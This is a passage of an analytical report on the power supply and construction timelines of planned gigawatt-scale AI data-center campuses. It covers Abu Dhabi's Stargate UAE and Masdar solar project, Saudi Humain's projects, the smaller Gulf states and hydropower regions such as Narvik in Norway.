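To produce that much, 5.2 GW of panels need the equivalent of 4.9 hours a day at full output. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* finds that in Las Vegas, 5 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries can supply a constant 1 kW on an average day. Assuming the same losses, this implies that the panels there get the equivalent of at least 5.1 hours at full output. If panels in Abu Dhabi do as well, Masdar's will produce about 26.7 GWh on an average day, about 4% more than required. The batteries also have 2 to 4 GWh to spare, which will help as they lose capacity with age.

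So the design works on an average day, but without much margin. It could fall short on a hazy December day or when dust has settled on the panels. In Ember's model of Muscat, a few hundred kilometres away in Oman, 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries would supply 1 GW in 99% of hours, falling short for about 88 hours a year. Masdar's project has slightly more storage but 13% less panel capacity, so it might fall short somewhat more often. Modern Power Systems reports that its panels are bifacial, meaning they also catch light reflected off the ground, which should make up part of the difference.

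Gaps in solar output matter less in the Gulf than they would elsewhere. The days are shortest in winter, when many gas plants stand idle and could supply a campus that is connected to the grid.

Masdar's project is expensive for a power station, but its cost is small compared with that of an AI campus. Taweelah C costs about $0.8 billion per gigawatt. Masdar's project costs more than seven times as much per gigawatt of firm power, though it burns no fuel. A campus with 1 GW of IT power would need 1.4 times the project's firm power, which would cost about $8.5 billion. Colossus 2, a campus of similar size, cost an estimated $35.8 billion.

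Supplying the full 5 GW campus this way would take seven such projects, with 36 GW of panels and 133 GWh of batteries. They would cost $43 billion and cover about 420 square kilometres, based on the 60 square kilometres that MEES gives for the first one. The UAE had 6.8 GW of renewables at the end of 2024, and its target for 2031 is just over 22 GW of clean capacity, including nuclear, according to *UAE’s clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (Rahman, 2025). Solar with batteries can therefore supply part of the campus by 2030, but most of the rest would have to come from gas.

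Masdar is making progress and expects the project to operate in 2027, but that date looks tight. The companies announced the project in January 2025 for a site further south, later moved it, and broke ground in October 2025. In May 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow agreed to supply 7.5 GWh of the batteries (AAP's *Sungrow and Masdar Sign 7.5GWh Energy Storage System* (2026)). Thirteen banks committed $5.1 billion in July. MEES reported that satellite images from about that time showed workers still clearing the site for panels. To finish by the end of 2027, Masdar would have to install about 300 MW of panels every month. Part of the project could well be running by then, but a full gigawatt of firm power seems more likely in 2028.

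### Heat, dust and water

Heat raises a campus's demand for power and reduces the supply. Gas turbines lose output because hot air is thinner, and solar panels become less efficient as they get hotter. Dust keeps sunlight from reaching the panels and clogs air filters, so operators have to clean both often.

The cost of this depends mostly on the PUE, and the evidence for the Gulf is poor. The IT Business Net release says that designers of new desert data centers in the UAE aim for about 1.18, but it doesn't say whether that figure is for a whole year or for the hottest day. The release makes arithmetic mistakes elsewhere, such as treating 5.2 terawatt-hours as more than 6. No gigawatt campus is running in the Gulf yet, so nobody has measured the PUE of one. Epoch AI's default of 1.4 seems safer for planning the power supply, though it may prove pessimistic because the newest AI servers use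 liquid cooling and can tolerate fairly warm water.

At a PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.18, a campus with 5 GW of IT power would need an extra 1.1 GW, more than Masdar's whole solar project will supply.

Evaporating water can lower the PUE, but it uses fresh water, which the Gulf has to make from seawater. Each kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates, so removing 1 GW of heat takes around 36,000 cubic metres a day, about 2% of the desalinated water that Dubai uses. Reverse osmosis, which pushes seawater through a membrane to remove the salt, needs roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so making this water would take only about 5 MW of electricity.

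Evaporative cooling therefore makes sense on energy grounds alone, even in a desert. But it works badly in the humid air near the coast, and it would make the campus depend on desalination plants and pipes as well as on the grid. Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy at least plans power, water, cooling and data centers as parts of one system, according to Alzaabi (2026) in *Resilience is built by design*.

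Many older Gulf plants make electricity and fresh water together, using waste heat to distil seawater, so they have to keep running whenever the country needs water. The National reports that Abu Dhabi is turning to reverse osmosis as these plants reach the end of their lives. The switch adds to electricity demand, but it also lets EWEC turn gas plants down when solar output is high.

### The 2026 war and the energy supply

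Iran fired missiles and drones at the UAE and other Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Alobaidli told The National in August that the conflict had not interrupted Abu Dhabi's power or water supply or damaged any of its assets. His statement warrants some caution because he is an official describing his own system. The investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes, according to DW.

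Other evidence on electricity is consistent with Alobaidli's account. In September, Warner (2026) reported in *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* that electricity use in Abu Dhabi had reached an all-time high, which a grid that had lost several large plants would have struggled to supply. Banks also kept lending after the war began, financing Masdar's solar project and Taweelah C. Saudi Arabia signed a contract for a 2.3 GW gas plant and opened a tender for 12 GWh of batteries, despite what MEES calls disruption from the conflict.

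Alobaidli was speaking about power and water, but a gas-fired campus also depends on gas fields, processing plants and pipelines. An attacker could cut Abu Dhabi's power output without hitting a single power station by striking the fuel supply, part of which comes from Qatar. Gas is also much harder to store on site than diesel, so a campus could keep only a small reserve. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, and 60 square kilometres of panels would be hard to destroy, although the substation that connects them to the grid is a much smaller target. The war has therefore strengthened the case for paying Masdar's higher price for at least part of the supply.

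## The UAE's planned 5 GW campus and what has been built

The two finished buildings at the UAE's campus have room for 200 MW, or 4% of the planned 5 GW. They took a year and a half to build, and there is no public evidence yet that any chips are running inside. The sponsors promised this first 200 MW for 2026 and have come close. They have been much vaguer about the timing of the next 800 MW and have never given a date for the remaining 4 GW.

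### The plan of May 2025

Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The campus was to cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) at a site that The Straits Times places near Al Dhafra Air Base. A square that size is about 7 km from corner to corner, so the buildings would be close enough to share a training run.

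A week later, G42 and five foreign companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that would be the first fifth of the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the president's website, describes the companies' roles. G42 builds the cluster through Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, each of which holds 72 AI chips, and Cisco provides security and networking. The Japanese investment group SoftBank also takes part, but the statement doesn't specify its role. G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

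Other partners have joined the project or may have been involved from the start. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as a partner. In November 2025 South Korea agreed to supply computing power and help build a power grid for the project, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

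The 200 MW, 1 GW and 5 GW figures come with very different commitments.

| Part of the campus | Dates the sponsors gave | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 200 MW | 2026, at one point the third quarter | Two finished buildings entering commissioning |
| Other 800 MW of Stargate UAE | None at launch, later a target of October 2028 | Builders mobilising for the next phase |
| Remaining 4 GW | None | No announced tenants, plan under revision |

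Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* noted at the launch that the companies gave no timeframe for the full gigawatt. Developing Telecoms noted that they gave none for the 5 GW either, and it describes the first gigawatt as IT load rather than total supply.

News reports use "first phase" for both the 200 MW and the 1 GW, so readers can easily overestimate how much has been built. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports on the two finished buildings and describes the first phase of the campus as complete in a photo caption, but only the 200 MW is complete.

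The sponsors also emphasized serving users in the region more than training models. The U.S. Department of Commerce described a regional platform from which American cloud companies could serve everyone within 3,200 km, which it put at nearly half of the world's population. (Semafor puts the number within that distance at 2.9 billion, or about a third.) Being near users speeds up responses but makes almost no difference to training. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* similarly stresses access to ChatGPT across the UAE and computing for the surrounding region. The GB300 can both train models and serve users, so OpenAI could still train a model there. But some of the first gigawatt will probably go to serving customers, which would leave less than 1 GW for any one training run.

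### Eighteen months of construction

Satellite images show land clearing for the first two buildings on 9 June 2025. By October, G42 had bought all the equipment with long delivery times, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. This seems more likely to mean equipment for the first 200 MW than for the whole gigawatt, because the rest of G42's update was about the first 200 MW. If so, the later buildings still have to wait for transformers and other equipment that data-center builders everywhere want.

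Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said at the time that he aimed to complete the cluster within three years, or by October 2028, but Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, which covered the same construction update, described the full timeline as yet to be confirmed.

Kamel reports in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the first 200 MW would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. This is the most specific date so far. More than 5,000 people were working on the site. Kamel gives the area of the campus as 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter less than the original figure, and doesn't explain the difference.

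The official figures then rose for a while. In *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (June 2026), the UAE Embassy promised the first 500 MW of the campus by the end of the year. The embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* repeats that number, but the embassy has also published a version of the same page that gives 200 MW. Nothing in the construction record supports 500 MW at this site. In November 2025 there was no clear sign of a third building, and a year later Khazna had finished only two.

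The embassy may have added together projects at different sites. Microsoft and G42 planned another 200 MW at Khazna's data centers by late 2026, according to The Circuit's *Microsoft, G42 to expand capacity of joint data centers in UAE* (2025). Khazna was also building a delayed 100 MW data center in Ajman. With the campus's 200 MW, these projects total exactly 500 MW. The match could be a coincidence, but a combined total is a more plausible explanation than three missing buildings.

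Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that work on the campus continued through the war with Iran, after the companies took steps to protect workers at the war's height. In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to commission them.

Khazna therefore missed the third-quarter date by at least two months, a small delay for a large project in a country under missile attack. But the pace was not exceptional, though Al Naqbi had said in 2025 that he didn't think anyone could make such fast progress elsewhere in the world. SpaceX had 239 MW running at Colossus 2 about eight months after it began clearing the land, while Khazna took 18 months to finish buildings for 200 MW and still had to switch them on.

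### Whether any chips are running

Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE's operational capacity as zero, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because its most recent satellite image of the site was already a year old when it last updated the page on 18 November 2026. Khazna's own announcement is better evidence, since a site that is only entering commissioning is very unlikely to be doing much computing. During commissioning, engineers test the power and cooling systems, usually with artificial loads, before using them to run expensive servers.

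Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced in May 2026 that the country had received its first batch of advanced Nvidia AI chips, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He didn't say how many there were or where they would go. SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) links the delivery to the campus, but the buildings there were still seven months from completion. AI chips lose value quickly, so G42 may well have installed them in another data center instead of storing them.

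The number of chips matters as well. Analysts at TrendForce, cited in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), estimate that a GB300 system with 72 chips draws about 140 kW. The first 200 MW would therefore hold about 1,400 systems, or 100,000 chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 such chips to G42. They would draw:

35,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 68 MW

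That is only a third of the first 200 MW, even though Semafor reported that G42 had secured the chips it needed for the first phase. Either the buildings will open partly empty, or Oracle or another partner is bringing more chips under a separate approval. Epoch AI thinks G42 and Oracle can together buy about 100,000 chips a year, which would be enough to fill both buildings.

The Stargate campus at Abilene gives a rough idea of how long the final steps take. Its first two buildings had 206 MW of IT power, almost the same as the pair in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI judged that Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026 and estimated that they were operational by 23 May. If the Abu Dhabi buildings also take about two months, they would be operational in February 2027. They could take longer, since they are the first buildings on a new site and the servers may not all be there.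 The companies may still start some of the chips before the end of 2026 and say they met their original date.

### When the full gigawatt could be ready

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Stargate UAE will reach 1 GW in January 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the cluster needs eight more buildings of 100 MW each, and that each will take 18 months to build, like the first two. If all eight had started in December 2025, they would have been ready around the middle of 2027. Epoch AI thought Khazna would more realistically stagger the starts over several months, as happened at Abilene, so it put the most likely date about half a year later.

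Khazna did not start work on the eight buildings in December 2025. A year later, it was still mobilising for the next phase, which usually means bringing in contractors, equipment and site offices. Epoch AI's projection should therefore be pushed back by about a year. Even if Khazna had started all eight buildings at once in December 2026, they would not be finished until June 2028.

| How the other eight buildings start | All ten buildings finished |
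| --- | --- |
| All in December 2026 | June 2028 |
| Spread out as in Epoch AI's median estimate | January 2029 |
| Two every six months from December 2026 | December 2029 |

These dates are slightly optimistic, because the first two buildings were finished after 18 months but were not yet operational. If commissioning took two months, the earliest date for a working gigawatt would be August 2028.

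Construction also looks unlikely to start on all eight remaining buildings at once. The first two needed more than 5,000 workers, so eight might need 20,000. The National describes the cluster as having five phases, presumably of 200 MW each. If so, the "next phase" that Khazna is preparing is probably only two more buildings. At one such phase every six months, the site would have about 600 MW at the end of 2028.

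But the later buildings could go up faster than the first two. Khazna now has a tested design and experienced crews, and it won't have to work through the worst months of the war again unless the fighting resumes. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle added more than 500 MW in nine months once construction was well under way. Khazna could still meet its October 2028 target if it starts most of the buildings by early 2027 and shortens each build by a few months.

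Early 2029 seems a reasonable central estimate for the full gigawatt, though it could come much later more easily than much earlier. Chip supply could delay it even if construction goes well. At 100,000 chips a year, filling the other 800 MW with GB300s would take four years, although newer chips draw more power each, so fewer would be needed, and the United States eased its export rules for the UAE in July 2026. Electricity is less likely to cause a delay, since Masdar's solar project should be supplying its full gigawatt of firm power by around 2028.

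### The other 4 GW

OpenAI and its partners have committed to only the first gigawatt. In September 2025, G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over the rest, a person with direct knowledge of the talks told Semafor. Google and Microsoft were the furthest along, but none of the companies had signed. A month later, G42's Talal Al Kaissi still described "deep discussions" with American cloud companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

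No company has publicly taken any of the 4 GW since. Microsoft's 200 MW expansion with G42, announced that November, comes closest, but the companies didn't place it on the campus. G42 has also looked for smaller customers. One of its ideas is to host "digital embassies", in which foreign governments would keep their data in the UAE as a precaution against disasters and cyberattacks. That might fill some buildings, but storing government records wouldn't require a gigawatt of power.

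Even if the campus were fully leased, a training run much larger than 1 GW would need one tenant to take several of the five gigawatts and fill them with compatible hardware. If Google, Microsoft and others each took a gigawatt, they would run their own work on it, and competitors are unlikely to lend each other their chips for months. G42 also wants to buy chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, not just Nvidia. This protects it against shortages, but a mix of chips is harder to use for a single run.

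The revised plan makes that less likely, because Reuters' sources expect everything after the first phase to go to several sites around the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. The government hasn't published a new plan, so some of the 4 GW could still be built beside Stargate UAE. So far, only 1 GW at this site has a developer, a customer and a target date.

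## Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states

Saudi Arabia has announced more AI capacity than the UAE but has made less progress so far. Most of the plans belong to Humain, an AI company set up in May 2025 by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain wants 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. The company says the war has not changed that schedule, but most of the data centers it is now building or putting out to tender start at about 100 MW each.

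### What the 2030 target requires

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data-center capacity of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. A subsidiary of the largest Saudi telecommunications company built nearly half of the country's data centers (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026, *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*), so much of the capacity probably serves ordinary business computing. The national total is less than half of Amazon's capacity at New Carlisle.

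Humain itself appears to be starting from almost nothing. Its AI cloud had 1.1 MW in operation in September 2026, according to Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. The company may run other hardware outside the cloud, but probably not enough to change the calculation. To reach its target by the end of 2030, Humain would have to add:

1,900 MW ÷ 4 years ≈ 475 MW a year

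Humain would have to add about as much capacity each year as the whole country has now. Saudi Arabia added about 400 MW between 2021 and early 2026, or less than 100 MW a year, so Humain would have to build about five times as fast as the whole country has. After that, the 2034 target would require more than 1 GW a year. The government's separate goal of 3 GW of data centers by 2030 works out to about 530 MW a year, so Humain would have to supply most of the national growth.

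New Carlisle has shown that a single American campus can grow this fast. But nobody has done it in Saudi Arabia, and most of Humain's projects are at an early stage. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the announcements.

| Project | Site | Power | Customer | Sponsors' date | Stage in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Saad campus | 130 km east of Riyadh | 6 GW, first building 100 MW | – | – | First building out to tender |
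| Oxagon campus, with DataVolt | Neom, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW, first phase 360 MW | Nebius, up to 50 MW | First part in late 2027 or 2028 | First 100 MW under construction |
| xAI partnership | – | 500 MW or more | xAI | – | Agreement |
| AMD and Cisco venture | – | Up to 1 GW, first phase 100 MW | Luma AI | First phase in 2026, all by 2030 | No reported opening |
| Nvidia expansion | – | Up to 84 MW | Unnamed US company, Humain's cloud | Late 2026 to August 2027 | Largest part awaits final agreements |
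| First two campuses | Riyadh and Dammam | 100 MW each at first | – | First phase by mid-2026 | Construction began in 2025 |
| MIS contract | Several data centers | 250 MW | Humain | – | Construction of the last 200 MW about to start |
| AirTrunk project | – | 250 MW | – | – | Bidding in April 2026 |

These projects add up to almost 10 GW, well above Humain's target for 2034, so some of them must overlap or Humain doesn't expect to finish them all. Overlap seems likely, because the deals with Nvidia, AMD and xAI are mainly about chips and customers, and most of the other rows are buildings that need both. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which Hancock also cites, assumed that Saudi Arabia would deliver about half of its announced capacity when it estimated the country's funding needs.

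### The 6 GW campus at Al-Saad

The campus at Al-Saad is the only Saudi project on the scale of the UAE's campus. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) describes a site of 24 square kilometres with six plots of 1 GW each. The site is about as compact as the UAE's, so one training run could in principle use all six plots. According to MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026), the 6 GW is IT power, and Humain plans to develop two plots first and the other four later.

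Work there is only beginning. Humain invited proposals for the roads, water and electrical network in May 2026 and had chosen a contractor by late September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain put the first data center out to tender in October, under a contract worth an estimated $1 billion for 100 MW, with an option to expand to 200 MW. If the winner starts in early 2027 and needs 18 months, as Khazna did for its first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, it would finish the building in the second half of 2028.

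MEED Projects lists a completion date of November 2029 for the campus. This can't sensibly refer to all 6 GW, since Humain is aiming for only 1.9 GW across the whole country by 2030. It may be the date for the infrastructure or the first phase. The listed budget of $48 billion almost certainly excludes the chips, since it comes to $8 million per megawatt, while Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt with its chips.

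The electrical plans are also smaller than the headline figure. The infrastructure tender includes a main grid supply point of 2,000 megavolt-amperes, which can deliver at most 2 GW. At a PUE of 1.4, that would support about 1.4 GW of IT power, but the first two plots would need 2.8 GW of supply. In November 2026, Humain signed a loan for substations, lines and grid connections to serve up to 1 GW of IT power, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). If the loan is for Al-Saad, Humain is preparing for a campus of roughly 1 GW, and most of the other 5 GW is still only reserved land.

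### DataVolt's campus at Neom

DataVolt, a Saudi data-center developer, agreed in February 2025 to build a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city. An initial $5 billion would pay for a first phase operating by 2028, according to the original press release, *$5 billion net-zero AI data center coming to NEOM* (2025), which is in the US register of foreign agents (FARA).

Accounts differ on the size of that first phase. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) says it was the full 1.5 GW. Epoch AI listed a first phase of 300 MW for 2028 and made a very rough guess of 2031 for the rest. The cost fits Epoch AI's figure better. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) says DataVolt is now spending $1 billion on a data center at Neom. This is presumably the 100 MW under construction, which would put the cost at $10 million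 per megawatt, the same as at Al-Saad. At that price, $5 billion would pay for 500 MW, which is more than Epoch AI's 300 MW but only a third of 1.5 GW.

Construction began at the end of August 2026. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) puts the first phase at 360 MW, of which HUMAIN and DataVolt are developing 100 MW together for 2028. DataVolt has therefore kept its 2028 target but reduced the capacity it promises by then from about 300 MW to 100 MW. The other 260 MW has no public date. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, stressed that a project of this size needs disciplined execution as well as capital. A week later, Martin reported that the company aimed to sharply cut the development time.

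The first customer, Nebius, would need it sooner. In October the Dutch company, which rents out AI computing, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says the site should start operating in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. That would be 13 to 16 months after construction began, slightly faster than Khazna's first buildings. A small first part could be ready by then. Fifty megawatts would run about 26,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, more than Meta used for Llama 3, but Nebius would probably divide them among several customers.

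The promise of clean power has also become vaguer. According to Chambers, DataVolt originally intended the campus to run entirely on renewable energy, but in its announcement NEOM now says only that the facility should "integrate renewable energy sources". Supplying 1.5 GW of IT power entirely from renewables would take about 11 GW of solar panels and 40 GWh of batteries, based on the proportions of Masdar's project in Abu Dhabi. Drawing on the grid as well would make the campus much easier to build.

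DataVolt's other Saudi project is smaller. MEED's *DataVolt seeks firms for Riyadh 72MW data centre* (2025) describes a site in Riyadh that would grow in four phases, the largest being 24 MW.

### The deals with American companies

Humain's agreement with xAI is the closest thing in Saudi Arabia to a large training campus with a known user. In November 2025 the two companies said they would build a network of data centers around a flagship site of 500 MW or more, according to Humain's release, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*. The first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300 chips and would help train future versions of xAI's Grok models as well as serve users, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025). At 140 kW for every 72 chips, it would draw:

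18,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW = 35 MW

That is about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity. The companies don't appear to have named a location for the 500 MW site or reported any construction there since. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which plans to have about 13 GW in 2027, so even the full Saudi site would be a minor addition.

Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco has a nearer deadline, which it has probably missed. The partners planned up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW in 2026. A November 2025 news report carried by LexisNexis said that the video-generation company Luma AI had taken all of the first 100 MW and that construction hadn't begun. If construction started that month and took 18 months, it would finish around May 2027. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that the partners announced an expansion in August 2026. There is no sign yet that the first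 phase has opened.

The October 2026 expansion with Nvidia is smaller but more definite. Humain plans to add up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides this into 14 MW of current chips, starting in late 2026, and 70 MW of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. An unnamed American customer would get 50 MW of the Vera Rubin chips by June 2027, and Humain's own cloud would get the other 20 MW a month or two later. Both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements. Saudi companies, unlike G42, also still need American licences for advanced chips.

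Some of the 84 MW is probably not new. In September, Humain said it would expand its cloud from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027. The October figures give the same total:

1.1 MW + 14 MW + 20 MW = 35.1 MW

So the October announcement probably added only the American customer's 50 MW to existing plans.

Amazon may put the most chips in one place. Its *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) describes up to 150,000 AI chips in a single facility, which TechAfrica News places in Riyadh. If all were GB300s, they would draw about 290 MW. Amazon also plans to use its own Trainium chips there and to serve customers around the world, so it is unlikely to give the whole facility to one training run.

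### One site or many

The Saudi plan would concentrate capacity at Al-Saad. The campus's first phase would provide 2 GW and the finished campus 6 GW, very close to Humain's national targets for 2030 and 2034. This suggests that Humain may have built its targets around the site.

Actual construction is spreading across several sites. Humain began building in both Riyadh and Dammam in 2025 and expected the first phase to enter service by mid-2026, according to Subramani's *Humain kicks off two 100MW AI campuses in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Its cloud had 1.1 MW in September, which suggests that this phase was either late or very small. Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi contractor, had a 50 MW order from Humain and received an order for another 200 MW in August 2026. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* says that the addition will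 go into several data centers. The Australian developer AirTrunk is planning another 250 MW with Humain, and contractors were preparing bids in April, according to MEED's *Firms prepare bids for 250MW Airtrunk data centre* (2026).

These places are too far apart to work as one campus. Riyadh is more than 1,000 km from Oxagon and nearly 400 km from Dammam, which is on the opposite coast. Companies could link them for a single training run, but they could do the same with much larger sites in the United States. Humain itself is planning a campus in the United States with the American company Global AI, and its press release lists large-scale model training among the uses.

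The largest Saudi site will probably have only 100 to 200 MW at the end of 2028. The first buildings at Al-Saad and Oxagon, the first phase with AMD and Cisco, and the Nvidia expansion add up to less than 400 MW even if none overlap. Humain would then need about 1.5 GW more in 2029 and 2030 to meet its target. The MIS and AirTrunk projects could supply up to a third of that, but it would be spread over several sites. Al-Saad could reach a gigawatt by the end of 2030 if Humain finds a large customer in the next year or so and starts many buildings at once, but a later date seems more likely.

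### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

None of the four smaller Gulf states appears to have announced a gigawatt training campus. Qatar has come closest, at least in funding. El Chmouri and Sazonov report that its wealth fund is forming a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to invest in AI infrastructure. That would buy about 530 MW, chips included, at the cost of Colossus 2, or 2 GW at the $10 million per megawatt of the Saudi buildings, though tenants would then have to bring their own chips. Qatar also has plenty of gas to power such a campus.

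Bahrain supplies 1.6 GW to a single aluminium smelter, slightly more than a campus with 1 GW of IT power would draw. A gigawatt site is therefore technically possible even in the smallest Gulf state, but it would need new power stations of its own. Oman could use solar panels and batteries, which did well in Ember's model of Muscat. Kuwait has a large wealth fund but is so short of electricity that it had to cut power to parts of the country in 2024 and 2025.

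A government that decided to build such a campus today would struggle to open it by 2030 because of the wait for gas turbines. Solar with batteries could be faster, but the host would also have to find a customer and get American approval for the chips.

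## Hydro-rich northern regions

Norway, Sweden, Iceland and several Canadian provinces get much of their electricity from decades-old dams, so a campus there could in principle open without waiting for new gas turbines. But existing customers already use nearly all of the firm power. The best-known project, at Narvik in northern Norway, has building contracts for 100 MW, and its developer can get a gigawatt elsewhere in the region only if other applicants leave the queue.

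### How a reservoir supplies firm power

The output of a hydropower station depends on how much water passes through its turbines and how far the water falls. With a fall of 300 metres and an efficiency of 90%, a steady 1 GW takes:

1 GW ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 300 m × 0.9) ≈ 380 m³ per second

That adds up to about 12 cubic kilometres of water a year. In the north, most of it arrives when the snow melts, but people use the most electricity in winter. A reservoir stores the meltwater until then, and operators can raise or lower power output within minutes. The power is cheap because the water costs nothing and customers paid off many of the dams long ago.

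Reservoirs can store water from one season for use in another, but they can't increase the total amount. Norway's hydropower stations generate only about half of what they could if their turbines ran at full power all year. A region's total turbine capacity is therefore much higher than the power it could reliably supply to a campus that runs day and night.

Dry years further limit how much power a utility can promise. Norwegian hydropower produces around 137 terawatt-hours in a normal year, but the energy available from water flowing into the reservoirs can differ by about 60 terawatt-hours between the wettest and driest years. Large reservoirs and imports cover much of the gap. A utility can sell the extra power from a wet year to its neighbours, but it can't commit that power under a 15-year contract.

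Much of the firm power also went to factories long ago. Governments built many northern dams to attract aluminium smelters and paper mills, which often buy electricity under decades-long contracts. In The Link's *The environmental cost of Montreal data centres*, physicist Normand Mousseau estimates that industry in Quebec uses roughly 12,000 MW, compared with about 200 MW for data centers.

The remaining surplus is spread over many valleys, often with weak lines to the cities, which is partly why the power is cheap. OpenAI and its partners cited abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity when they chose Narvik, according to ITPro. But weak lines also make it hard to bring a gigawatt to one place. A strong new line to the south would help a large campus, but it would also let southern customers bid for the surplus. A region may therefore have a gigawatt or more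 to spare on average but be able to offer only a few hundred megawatts at any one site.

The prices in the table are rough, and the Nordic ones are 2024 wholesale prices without taxes or grid charges.

| Region | Firm power to spare | Price per kWh | How large users get power | A leading site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Norway | Hundreds of MW, with a full queue | 3 US cents | Queue for projects that are ready to build | Narvik, 230 MW planned |
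| Northern Sweden | Several GW, mostly used further south | 3 US cents | Application to the grid company | Meta's data center in Luleå |
| Finland | Little from hydropower | 5 US cents | Application to the grid company | Nebius in Mäntsälä, up to 75 MW |
| Iceland | Very little | 4 US cents | Contract with a power company | Several sites of tens of MW |
| Quebec | None at the winter peak | 5 US cents, 9 proposed | Government approval above 5 MW | QScale in Lévis, 142 MW |
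| British Columbia | Little | 5 US cents | Competition for a capped amount | Bell, 500 MW over six sites |

### What happened to Stargate Norway

In July 2025 OpenAI, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker launched Stargate Norway at Kvandal, just outside Narvik. Nscale (2025) said the goal was to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs at the site by the end of 2026, and that the site would start with 230 MW and might later add 290 MW. OpenAI wrote that it welcomed the opportunity to be an "initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers, and this wording left it free to withdraw.

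OpenAI had wanted about half of the 230 MW, according to Quartz (2026), but walked away without signing a contract. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there, on top of an earlier commitment worth $6.2 billion. Microsoft will start renting the new chips in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*

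The campus is therefore going ahead later than planned and with a different customer. In September, Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW. Work had started and should finish in 2027. Fenstad still names OpenAI as the customer, but Bloomberg's account is more specific and seems more reliable. Teige (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* that an Nvidia partner in northern Norway was still preparing to install tens of thousands of chips in late November. The original target of 100,000 by the end of the year is out of reach.

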